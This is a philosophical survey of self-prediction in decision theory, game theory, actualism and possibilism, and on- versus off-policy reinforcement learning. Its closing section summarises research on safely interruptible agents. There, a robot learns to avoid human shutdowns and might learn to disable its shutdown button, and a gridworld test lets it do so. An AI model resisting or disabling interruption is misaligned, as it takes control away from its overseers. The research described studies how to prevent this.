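In 2007 Andy Egan presented several cases that he took to refute causal decision theory. In one, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

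Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and things as they are at 0. He thinks he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses the button and 5% likely if he doesn't. If *b* is his credence that he will press it, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9*b*, and pressing is worth 4.5 − 99*b*. If he is sure he won't press it, pressing is worth 4.5, so causal decision theory tells him to press. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because Paul would be choosing the act he expects to lead to the worse outcome. But once Paul is sure he will press, pressing is worth −94.5.

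Armendt replies to another of Egan's cases with the same structure. Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. She is a good shot, but she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Applied to Paul, Armendt's answer is that Egan uses Paul's later beliefs to criticise advice that was right for his first ones. As soon as Paul expects to press, causal decision theory recommends not pressing. Armendt suggests that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after this one revision. If Paul revised his beliefs again, he would notice that a person who doesn't press is probably not a psychopath, and pressing would look attractive again. His beliefs settle when *b* is 1/22. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, and pressing is worth as much as not pressing.

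This answers the charge that the theory recommends acts people expect to turn out badly, but it doesn't fully explain the intuition that Paul shouldn't press. Once Paul's probabilities for his acts stop changing, the theory permits either option, yet most people who have the intuition don't think the options are equally good. Joyce suggests that the framing of the example and loss aversion may contribute to the intuition. That fits Paul's case fairly well, since he could gain 10 or lose 100.

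*Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* examines how risk aversion affects this kind of deliberation, using Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person can give the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose Paul weights the chance of the better outcome by its square. If he is sure that he won't press, that chance is 0.95 and its square is 0.9025. Pressing is then worth −100 + 0.9025 × 110, or about −0.7, so he prefers not to press even when he is most confident that he isn't a psychopath. His decision is therefore stable and agrees with Egan's intuition. But this result depends on how cautious he is, and with a smaller loss at stake, the same degree of caution would leave him undecided again.

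Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's counterexamples and proposes a new theory that stays as close as possible to causal decision theory. But it may be hard for a new theory to avoid instability altogether. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* derives instability from some minimal assumptions and a principle that many people would find obvious. Suppose that Death will keep his appointment only if a die lands on six, and that the two cities are equally good if it doesn't. According to the principle, Tereza should then rank the cities as she would if she supposed that the die lands on six. Causal decision theory satisfies this principle, but someone could accept the principle without accepting the rest of the theory.

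### Decisions that reinforce themselves

Tereza's decision is self-frustrating, since each city looks worse the more she expects to go there. Other decisions are self-reinforcing. In the example of the chef who guessed the diner's order, causal decision theory recommends that the diner order red if her credence that she will do so is above 3/7, and white if it is below. Skyrms's rule then moves her towards certainty that she will order the recommended wine. Her starting credence therefore determines which wine she orders, whereas Tereza ends up with the same credences wherever she starts.

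Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden discuss both kinds of decision in "Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions". Hájek reports their argument that in some problems a person gets the right result only if she has a low credence that she will take a manifestly bad option. For example, a woman may open only one of two drawers. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $10 in the left-hand drawer if he predicted that she would open it, or $100 in the right-hand drawer if he predicted that she would open that one. He has left the other drawer empty.

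If *c* is her credence that she will open the left-hand drawer, that drawer has an expected value of 0.1 + 9.8*c* dollars and the right-hand one 99 − 98*c*. She should open the right-hand drawer for most values of *c*, but above about 0.92 the left-hand one looks better because she is nearly certain that the other is empty. At 0.95, the left-hand drawer is worth $9.41 and the right-hand one $5.90. Revising her credences then only makes her more confident that she will open the left-hand drawer, and she ends up with $10, while people who open the right-hand one usually get $100.

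She could reply that the money isn't in the right-hand drawer, and on her evidence she is probably correct. It is hard to say what was wrong with her credence of 0.95. At that credence, causal decision theory favors the left-hand drawer, so it can't fault the credence for leading her to the worse choice. Perhaps her record shows that she is usually sensible about money, in which case 0.95 ignores her evidence. But if she has a long record of opening left-hand drawers, her credence may be reasonable, and causal decision theory gives her no reason to break the habit. Evidential decision theory recommends the right-hand drawer whatever she expects to do, because her expected payoff is $99 if she opens it and $9.90 if she opens the left-hand one.

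Khan uses a model of Huttegger's to show that the starting point can matter for an evidential theorist too. In the model, which builds on the tickle defence, a person's act gradually stops being evidence about anything else as she deliberates. This leads an evidential theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal theorist would.

To apply the model to Tereza, let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *y* the probability that he is there if she goes. Staying is worth 10*x* and going is worth 9 − 10*y*, so the two are equal when *x* + *y* = 0.9. As she deliberates, *x* and *y* move towards each other. Khan thinks they most plausibly meet at their average, in which case their sum never changes. If the sum is above 0.9, she becomes certain to stay, and if it is below 0.9, she becomes certain to go. When the book is correct for 90% of those who stay and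 90% of those who go, *x* + *y* is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so she stays. If it is correct for 95% of those who stay but only 80% of those who go, the sum is 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85, so she goes.

Deliberating in this way never changes the gap between the two values, so it ends with the verdict evidential decision theory would have given at the start. Khan concludes that it reconciles evidential and causal decision theorists only if *x*, *y* and the agent's act credence change at exactly the right relative speeds, which seems forced. The model works for Newcomb's problem because the gap does change there, and taking both boxes looks better once the choice is no longer evidence.

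### A coin that Death can't predict

Arntzenius's mixed act differs from letting a coin decide. When her deliberation settles, Tereza gives probability 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo, so going to either city seems to give her about an even chance of survival. But she also knows that the book is right 90% of the time, both about people who go to Aleppo and about people who stay, so her credence that she will die is 0.9. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

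Suppose a trader offers her a fair coin that not even the book's author can predict. If she lets it choose her city, she has a one-half chance of survival wherever Death is, and a one-half chance of paying for the journey. The coin is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, the same as each city is worth to her once her deliberation has settled, so she won't pay anything for it. Yet half of the people who use the coin survive, compared with only one in ten of those who pick a city themselves. Arif Ahmed raised a difficulty of this kind for causal decision theory in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues from his counterexample that the theory's dependency hypotheses leave something out, and uses it to motivate a rival called functional decision theory.

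If Tereza should pay a small sum for the coin, then the resting point doesn't fully determine what she should do. This seems to me the most serious problem for Joyce's treatment, because it doesn't depend on an odd starting credence or a shortage of time.

She may not have a coin, or Death may punish people who use one. In a version by Paul Weirich, Death would know if the man tried to randomise, and would interrupt his other appointments to find him. Armendt considers such rules a restrictive addition to the problem, but also warns against "solving" a problem by giving the agent an option she didn't have. On Skyrms's approach she has only the two cities to choose from, and 0.4375 describes her indecision without giving her a way to end it.

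### Whether the numbers are credences

A defender of the strong thesis can accept this arithmetic but deny that *p* is a credence. Skyrms calls *p* the agent's "state of indecision", and Levi might treat it as the strength of an unfinished intention.

But at each step Tereza works out how likely Death is to be in Aleppo by treating *p* as the probability that she will go there. If she can't have a credence about where she will go, then, as with the diner and the lamb, she can't have one about where Death is, and causal decision theory can't compare the cities.

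Price's proposal that act credences are "muted" during deliberation doesn't fit this model either, because here they affect the choice at every step. Hájek makes this point when he says we may need them "to speak, and speak loudly". Liu and Price allow credences that come from tentative deliberation, so they can accept every revision in the table, but not a starting credence of 0.2 based on her record of running away from trouble. In Death in Damascus she could start from any other credence and still end at 0.4375, but without a starting credence of this kind, the diner and the woman with the drawers would have no basis for moving toward one option rather than the other.

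## Whether players in a game know their own strategies

In Death in Damascus, Tereza's credence about where Death would be depended on what she expected to do. But Death had filled in his appointment book weeks earlier, so only Tereza had a choice to make. In a game, all the players have choices to make. Ann's and Bob's results each depend on what the other does, so Ann has to think about what Bob expects her to do, and she has beliefs about her own act too.

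Epistemic game theory studies what players would have to believe about a game and each other to play it in a particular way. Giacomo Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) sets out the standard model. It has a set of states, each describing one way the game might go and fixing a strategy for every player. For each player at each state, the model lists the states she considers possible. She believes something if it is true at all of those states, and some models add probabilities. A strategy is a plan for the whole game, or simply an act if everyone acts once and at the same time.

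Nearly all these models also assume that a player has the same strategy at every state she considers possible. So she knows her own strategy, though she can be mistaken or unsure about what the others will do.

### After the choice and during it

This assumption is harmless if the model describes people who have already chosen. Bonanno takes "Ann chooses to yield" to mean that she has irrevocably made up her mind. *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2010) similarly supposes that each player has privately selected a strategy and nobody has yet exchanged any information. Such a player is like a diner who has ordered without hearing what her friend ordered, and even the strong thesis allows her to know her own order.

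The usual definition of rationality also fits this reading, because it evaluates a choice the player has already made. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (Bonanno, 2015) defines a player as rational at a state if no other strategy would give her a higher expected payoff, given what she believes about her opponents' choices.

If the model describes Ann while she is still deciding, the assumption that she knows her own strategy conflicts with the weak thesis. Whether this conflict matters depends on whether the main results of game theory are only about choices already made.

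### Chicken

Ann and Bob are driving towards each other. Each can yield by swerving or dare by driving straight on. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

| | **Bob yields** | **Bob dares** |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own part. If it tells Ann to yield, it is equally likely to have told Bob to yield or to dare. If he obeys, yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to her on average and daring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If it tells her to dare, she knows that it told Bob to yield, so daring is worth 7 and yielding 6. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does. Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each driver gets 5 on average, the mean of 6, 2 and 7.

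In "Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality" (1987), Aumann argued that players can be in such an equilibrium without any device. He assumed that the players share a prior, a single probability distribution over the states, and that each player is rational at every state. The probabilities of the outcomes then form a correlated equilibrium. For Chicken, the model could look like this:

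| **State** | **Ann** | **Bob** | **Prior** | **Ann's credence that Bob yields** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | yields | yields | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **2** | yields | dares | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **3** | dares | yields | 1/3 | 1 |

At states 1 and 2 Ann knows only that she yields, so she is uncertain what Bob does. At state 3 she knows that she dares, which she does only at that state, so she is certain that Bob yields. Her own choice now gives her the same information as the device's message. This is why Aumann's argument needs the own-strategy assumption. Because Ann knows her act and it is her best reply to her beliefs at every state where she performs it, it is also her best reply on average over those states, as a correlated equilibrium requires.

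The prior gives Ann a probability of 1/3 for her own daring. Rabinowicz points out that any common prior over combinations of acts gives players probabilities for their own acts, because the probability of an act is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that contain it. If Ann has the 1/3 credence while choosing, she violates the strong thesis. Levi therefore thinks the thesis matters a great deal to anyone who takes correlated equilibrium seriously.

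The conflict is easy to avoid if the device is real. In the morning, Ann can give probability 1/3 to the device telling her to dare, and Levi allows her to predict her later choice from that. When she gets the message and starts to deliberate, she needs a credence only about what the device told Bob.

Without a device she has no message, and she can't learn anything from her choice until she has made it. Suppose she uses the credences in the table anyway. If she follows evidential decision theory, daring is worth 7 and yielding is worth 4, so she dares. Bob reasons in the same way, and they crash, although the prior gave a crash probability 0. If she follows causal decision theory and her credence that she will dare is *d*, her credence that Bob will yield is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. Daring is then better if *d* is above 1/3, and yielding is better if it is below. At exactly 1/3, which is her credence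 under the prior, each act is worth about 4.67 and she has no reason to prefer either. From any other credence, Skyrms's rule for revising act credences would take her further from 1/3. Aumann's theorem is still true of players who have chosen, but it doesn't explain how they could have reached their choices by reasoning from the prior.

### Whose prior it is

Someone who accepts the strong thesis could say that the prior belongs to an observer rather than to the players. Liu (2013) argues for this in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*. He distinguishes the probabilities a theorist gives to whole states from those a player gives to her opponents' acts, and thinks it untenable to treat the theorist's probabilities as the player's own prior. He adds that Aumann described the players as conforming to Savage's theory, even though that theory gives acts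 no probabilities. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, derives a similar restriction on priors from a general principle that choices must not be circular. He compares this principle to those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with the logical paradoxes.

In Chicken, an observer can recover the whole prior from credences that the players can have under the strong thesis. Ann's credence that Bob yields is 1/2 given that she yields and 1 given that she dares, and Bob has matching credences about her. Let *p* be the probability that Ann yields and *q* the probability that Bob does. Then *q* = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) and *p* = *q*/2 + (1 − *q*), so both are 2/3. The same method gave the chooser in Newcomb's problem a credence of 0.5 in taking one box. Each player needs only two of the four conditional credences, and only someone who accepts all four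 is committed to a 1/3 probability that Ann dares.

The drawback is that Ann may not share Bob's opinion of her. The usual reason for assuming a common prior is that people with the same information should have the same credences, so any disagreement comes from a difference in information. If the prior is only an observer's, this reason no longer applies, and we need another explanation of why Ann's and Bob's credences should fit into a single distribution. Rabinowicz, who defends act credences, admits that he doesn't know how to relax the common prior assumption without losing the results that depend on it.

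### Nash equilibrium without a common prior

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, possibly random, in which each is a best reply to the others. In Chicken, one equilibrium has each driver yield with probability 2/3 and dare with probability 1/3, independently of the other. In "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger called the probabilities a player assigns to her opponents' acts her conjecture. They proved that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know each other's conjectures, and know that both are rational.

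Suppose Ann and Bob are each 2/3 confident that the other will yield. Ann knows Bob's conjecture about her and knows that he is rational, so any act she thinks he might perform must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same is true of Bob's beliefs about her. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires. Neither driver has to choose at random, because the 2/3 probability that Ann yields represents Bob's uncertainty about what she will do.

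This result suits the strong thesis well. The model does include self-knowledge, since a player's type describes her beliefs and also fixes her act. The condition that both players know that both are rational also implies that Ann knows she is rational herself. But the reasoning above uses only what each player knows about the other, so someone who accepts the strong thesis could drop both assumptions. Liu adapts Aumann and Brandenburger's model this way by defining types only over other people's acts.

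It is still odd that Ann knows that Bob, who is well informed, is 2/3 confident that she will yield, but is not allowed to adopt his credence. For three or more players, the theorem also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, so the problem of assigning probabilities to one's own acts returns.

### Believing only in other people's rationality

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality. Levi objects that a player who knows she is rational, and has worked out which options are rational, also knows that she won't take any of the others. This violates the weak thesis.

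Rabinowicz defends a repair by Schick, who accepts the weak thesis. Schick's repair replaces knowledge with belief and drops each player's belief in her own rationality. Everyone believes that everyone *else* is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Rabinowicz calls this mutual belief in rationality.

A game from Andrés Perea, which Bonanno discusses in a later paper, shows how much this weaker assumption can do. Ann chooses between *c* and *d*, and Bob chooses between *e*, *f* and *g*:

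| | ***e*** | ***f*** | ***g*** |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***c*** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| ***d*** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Whatever Ann does, *g* gives Bob less than *e*. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she can ignore *g*, and then *c* gives her 2 and *d* gives her 1. If Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational, he expects her to choose *c*, and his best act is then *e*. He has found the solution without assuming that he is rational. He has to believe that Ann doesn't expect him to choose *g*, but not that she is right. Under common belief in rationality, he would also believe, before choosing, that he will choose *e*.

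The repair wouldn't work with knowledge. Whatever someone knows is true, so if Bob knows that Ann knows that he is rational, he can infer that he is. The repair also requires Bob to be rather incurious. If he thinks Ann has good grounds for trusting his judgment, he has the same grounds himself, and nothing in the game prevents him from noticing this. But Schick and Rabinowicz need to show only that the solution doesn't depend on his noticing it, and in games like this one it doesn't. Levi replies that one still has to check whether the rest of game theory can work without common knowledge and common priors. Mutual belief doesn't restore the common prior.

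### What she would believe if she did something else

If Ann knows that she yields, judging whether she is rational means comparing yielding with an act she knows she won't perform. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of counterfactual conditionals, "if she dared, she would get 7" is true at a state if she gets 7 at the most similar states where she dares. But it isn't obvious which states those are. At state 1 in the table for Chicken, Ann yields and is 50% confident that Bob yields. If we keep that credence when we suppose that she dares, daring is worth 3.5 and yielding 4, so she is right to yield. But if we take the most similar state to be state 3, the only one in the model where she dares, she would be certain that Bob yields, and daring would be worth 7.

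Whether yielding is rational therefore depends on what we assume Ann would believe if she departed from her strategy. Aumann's definition keeps her beliefs about Bob fixed. Stalnaker defended this for games in which everyone chooses independently, arguing, in a passage Bonanno quotes, that one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players".

Eduardo Zambrano proposed a definition of rationality in 2004 that compares a player's acts using the beliefs she would have if she switched, which can give the wrong result. Bonanno applies it to a game like Chicken in which both drivers dare and each correctly believes that the other will. Ann gets nothing and would do better to yield. But suppose that if she yielded, she would believe that Bob was yielding too. Daring has a higher payoff than yielding when Bob yields, so Zambrano's definition counts her as rational.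 Bonanno notes that the definition agrees with Aumann's if we also assume that her beliefs about Bob stay the same when she switches.

### Identical players

Holding beliefs fixed is harder to defend if Ann thinks that Bob will do whatever she does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (Gilboa 1993) reconsiders an argument that rational and identical players should cooperate. Gilboa thinks the example points to a possible inconsistency in the usual way of modelling knowledge and decision, whether or not the argument succeeds. He advises against assuming that people know their own choices.

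A model with only two states, "both cooperate" and "both defect", shows the difficulty. At the first state, Ann knows that she cooperates and therefore knows that Bob does. Cooperating is irrational for her under Aumann's definition, which holds Bob's act fixed, because defecting would then give her 3. But no state in the model has Ann defecting while Bob cooperates, and she knows that this won't happen. If she doesn't yet know her own choice, she knows only that she will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, which seems to favour cooperating.

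Causal decision theorists answer that the outcome with one defector is still causally possible, even though Ann is sure it won't occur. Bonanno replies that Ann's belief that Bob will match her may be far-fetched but need not be irrational. He borrows Aumann's example of a player who knows that two others went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. She can reasonably expect them to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. Bonanno sees no reason why one of the two couldn't expect the same of herself and the other. Spohn develops the same idea with his "dependency equilibria", which include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

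The business school example shows that Ann's belief is coherent, but a model of what the players know doesn't settle what she should do. The third player only has to predict, while Ann also has to decide whether to treat the match between her act and Bob's as a reason to cooperate. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about the same question in Newcomb's problem.

### Players who have not yet chosen

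Bonanno's own models drop the own-strategy assumption. They describe a player's beliefs while she is considering her options, and treat each option as open. A state still records what she goes on to do, but her beliefs don't include it. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will yield in Chicken. She considers two states possible, one in which she yields and gets 6 and one in which she dares and gets 7. Her beliefs are the same whichever she does, so she is rational if she dares and irrational if she yields.

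These models need no theory of what would have happened otherwise. Bonanno reads "if I dare, I will get 7" as a material conditional, which means only "either I don't dare or I get 7". Logicians usually consider this too weak, because it is true whenever the speaker doesn't dare. If Ann knew that she was going to yield, she would have to accept "if I dare, I will get a million". But while both acts are open to her, she considers a state possible in which she dares and gets 7, so she rejects the sentence about the million. Bonanno defends this reading in "The Material Conditional is sufficient to model deliberation" (2023). The reading relies on the weak thesis, since the conditionals are useful to Ann only because she doesn't know what she will choose.

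Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, extends the approach to games with several moves and leaves out strategies. A strategy has to specify what a player would do even in situations that never arise. Suppose that, in the game with Perea's payoffs, Ann can first choose to end the game, which gives her 3 and Bob nothing. If Bob took her refusal as no evidence about her next move, he would expect *c* and choose *e*. If he reasoned that she would turn down 3 only in the hope of getting 4, he would expect *d* and choose *f*. In both cases Ann does better to take the 3, so Bob's strategy describes a move he never makes. Bonanno's states record only the moves that players actually make, and include a player's beliefs only when it is her turn.

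These models satisfy the strong thesis because Ann's beliefs are all-or-nothing. She considers each of her acts possible and gives neither a probability. Bonanno says one could extend the analysis to probabilities, but a single distribution over the states she considers possible would again give her a credence that she will dare. To satisfy the strong thesis, the model would need a separate distribution for each of her acts.

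The models also allow Ann to believe that Bob will match her choice, so they don't determine what she should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Levi's thesis, they restrict only her beliefs about the choice she is making now. Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes in support, would also exclude beliefs about one's own choice only within what he calls an "atom of decision".

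## Predicting one's own later choices: on-policy and off-policy valuation

Sometimes the value of what a person does now depends on what she will do later. Levi allows her to have credences about choices she isn't making yet, so even under the strong thesis she can estimate how likely she is to follow through. Rabinowicz notes that she may need such estimates, since choosing the first of several steps may require predicting the later ones, which may in turn require assuming that she will be rational later. It is less clear whether she should treat her later choices as facts to be predicted, since she will be the one making them.

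### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers discuss this question through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) gave the first version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In their version, an editor invites the professor to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, although nothing prevents him from writing it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable who will at least write something.

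Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. The professor knows from experience that he is 90% likely not to write. If he predicts his later conduct, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so he should decline. If he assumes that he will take the best available option at each stage, accepting is worth 10, so he should accept.

Philosophers call these two approaches actualism and possibilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists hold that a person ought to do whatever would turn out best, given how she would actually act later. Possibilists hold that she ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Both can agree that the professor is able to accept and write, but they disagree about whether this ability matters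 when he answers the editor. Most actualists and possibilists assume, for simplicity, that there is a definite fact about what he would do. The 90% figure replaces that fact with a credence. *Probabilism* develops a third position for people who think freedom requires an open future.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. In another version of the case, the professor agrees to write comments on a student's job talk, never does, and the student gets no job. A friend who knew him would surely advise him to decline. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept and write the comments but, *given* that he won't write them, he ought to decline. Fred Feldman adds that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. Feldman's reply is less useful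 when the professor is advising himself, because he can't knowingly give himself false advice and act on it.

Critics of actualism complain that it lets people off too easily, since the professor's own laziness excuses him from accepting. It also seems to give him two duties he can't both fulfil, one to decline and one to accept and write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that the professor ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason wouldn't hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which they also separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Which options to compare depends on what one is asking. This removes the contradiction, but the professor still has to answer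 the editor tonight, so he needs to know how likely he is to write. Louise, who set out the argument about agents and objects, applies the same distinction to someone thinking of committing herself to a life of sacrifice.

### Plans and single steps

The problem also arises outside morality. In an example from Christopher Woodard, it would be best for Smith to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board if she bought one. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her not boarding is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket.

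Decision theorists distinguish two ways of handling one's own later choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each later stage and picks the best first step given those predictions. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and carries it out because she settled on it, even if she would otherwise prefer something else when the time comes. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

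Sophisticated choice resembles actualism, but resolute choice differs from possibilism. Possibilists tell the professor to accept even if he won't write. A resolute professor accepts and then writes, so his forecast is correct when he values accepting at 10.

He also has to predict whether he can be resolute. If a firm resolution would raise his chance of writing from 10% to 40%, accepting would be worth 4 and he should still decline. If it would raise the chance to 60%, accepting would be worth 6 and he should accept. Like the runner deciding whether to pay for a training group, he needs credences about his later conduct to work this out.

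Vavova thinks predicting one's future self may be fine for someone who only wants a forecast, but not for someone deliberating about what her future self will do, because she would be ignoring her own agency. The professor is both forecasting and deliberating. But whatever he resolves tonight, he will have to decide again when the book arrives. He needs a forecast of that decision, and making one doesn't stop him from trying to influence it.

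He might instead treat a whole plan as one option. Decision theorists usually draw a choice in stages as a tree, called its extensive form, but they can also rewrite it as a single choice among complete plans, called its normal form. The professor would then choose among accepting and writing (worth 10), accepting and not writing (0), and declining (5), and he would pick the first. Theorists often treat the two forms as equivalent, but Levi argues that the crowding-out thesis rules this out. The reason seems to be that the professor may have a credence about writing when it is a later choice in the tree, but not when it is part of the plan he is choosing now.

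Levi wants to reject the equivalence because Peter Hammond used it to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thinks conflicting values and indeterminate probabilities can leave a rational person without a complete ranking.

Levi's conclusion about the professor looks right, but it doesn't depend on the crowding-out thesis. Levi also requires an agent to be sure that her choice would take effect, and the professor can't be sure that choosing "accept and write" tonight would get the review written. So Hájek, who accepts that agents can have credences about their own acts, could reject the list of plans too. If the professor could dictate the whole review while on the phone to the editor, accepting and writing might well be a single option.

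### Two rules for learning what an action is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Two standard algorithms differ much as actualists and possibilists do.

The program keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After taking the action, it receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new state *s′*. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards a target, which is *r* plus the estimated value of what comes next. A discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The rules differ in what they assume about the next action:

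| **Rule** | **Target** | **Assumption about the next action** |
|---|---|---|
| **SARSA** | *r* + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) | It is *a′*, the action the program really takes next, even if it picked that action at random |
| **Expected Sarsa** | *r* + γ Σ P(*a*) Q(*s′*, *a*) | It is each possible action with probability P(*a*), the probability that the program's present policy gives it |
| **Q-learning** | *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a*) | It is the action with the highest estimate, whatever the program really does |

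SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is an on-policy rule because it estimates the value of the policy the program is following. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while the program may be following another.

If the professor learned by these rules with γ = 1, Q-learning's target for accepting would be 10 once he had learned what writing is worth. SARSA's would be 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the other time, an average of 1. Expected Sarsa would calculate that average from the probabilities of his own next acts. If those probabilities made the best act certain, Expected Sarsa would be the same as Q-learning. So the possibilist's valuation is the one he would reach by prediction if he were certain of doing the best thing later.

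The standard illustration is a task called cliff walking. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows of 12 squares and must reach the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the robot back to the start. To keep exploring, the robot's program makes the move with the highest estimated value 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random.

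The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the cliff edge. Eleven of those steps, including the first, start from squares next to the cliff, and each has a 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. The chance of at least one fall is about 24%, so falls lower the total reward by more than 20 on average. Walking along the top row takes only four extra steps.

Suppose the robot has just moved to a square beside the cliff, ten steps from the goal. The program's estimates are −10 for moving right, −12 for moving up or left, and −113 for moving down over the edge. If γ is 1, Q-learning's target for the move that brought the robot here is −1 − 10 = −11, whatever the robot does next. SARSA's target is −11 if the robot goes right, which has a probability of 92.5%. It is −13 if the robot goes up or left and −114 if it goes over the cliff. The average is about −13.7. The chance of these other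 moves lowers SARSA's estimates at every square along the edge, so it learns the longer route.

Q-learning learns the shortest route but earns less reward than SARSA during training because the robot sometimes falls. If the robot gradually stops making random moves, both rules end up with the shortest route.

Which valuation is more useful therefore depends on whether the lapses will continue. In a different small task in the textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning*, Q-learning assigns a value of 23.28 to going up and 19.48 to going right, however much the program explores. If 10% of the program's moves are random, SARSA also assigns the higher value to going up, 13.95 against 13.04. If 20% are random, it assigns the higher value to going right, 9.27 against 7.90, because going up leads to a place where exploring is dangerous. The chapter recommends SARSA for a program that will keep exploring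 after its release, and Q-learning for one that learns first and then stops exploring.

The comparison with the professor has limits. The robot's lapses are random experiments that its programmer wanted, while the professor freely chooses his and could avoid them. SARSA also doesn't explicitly forecast its own actions. Its estimates reflect what has happened after each action.

Both rules are consistent with the strong thesis in one way, because the program compares its present moves without using the probability of making any of them. But a robot that falls off the cliff returns to the start and faces the same choice again, under the same policy. If it has a probability for what it would do there next time, and knows that the same policy governs its present move, it has a probability for that move too. Levi's distinction between present and later choices is hard to maintain when one policy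 determines both, as Hájek found when he expected to choose the same food on two consecutive Tuesdays.

### When someone may override the later act

A program's later actions may also differ from its policy because a person intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. If we ignore how long each job takes, going outside is now worth 0.5 on average, so the interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go outside. A robot that learned how the shutdown button worked might also learn to disable it.

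Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than an event in its surroundings, so that it looks as if the robot had decided to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

The agent therefore acts on a forecast that may be false. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or earn 1 per step by moving somewhere it may be interrupted. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Staying is worth 1.8 in total, while moving is worth 2 without interruptions but no more than 1.75 if the chance of interruption is at least one half. An agent that predicts the interruptions stays, so by their definition it isn't safely interruptible. A safely interruptible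 agent moves and earns less than it would by staying.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because the policy it learns doesn't depend on the one the agent follows. SARSA isn't, although a simple change makes it so. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite task in which the agent keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so early in training some interruptions must fail, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. The result also holds only in the limit of infinite training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which a robot can disable its interruption mechanism by taking a longer path, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

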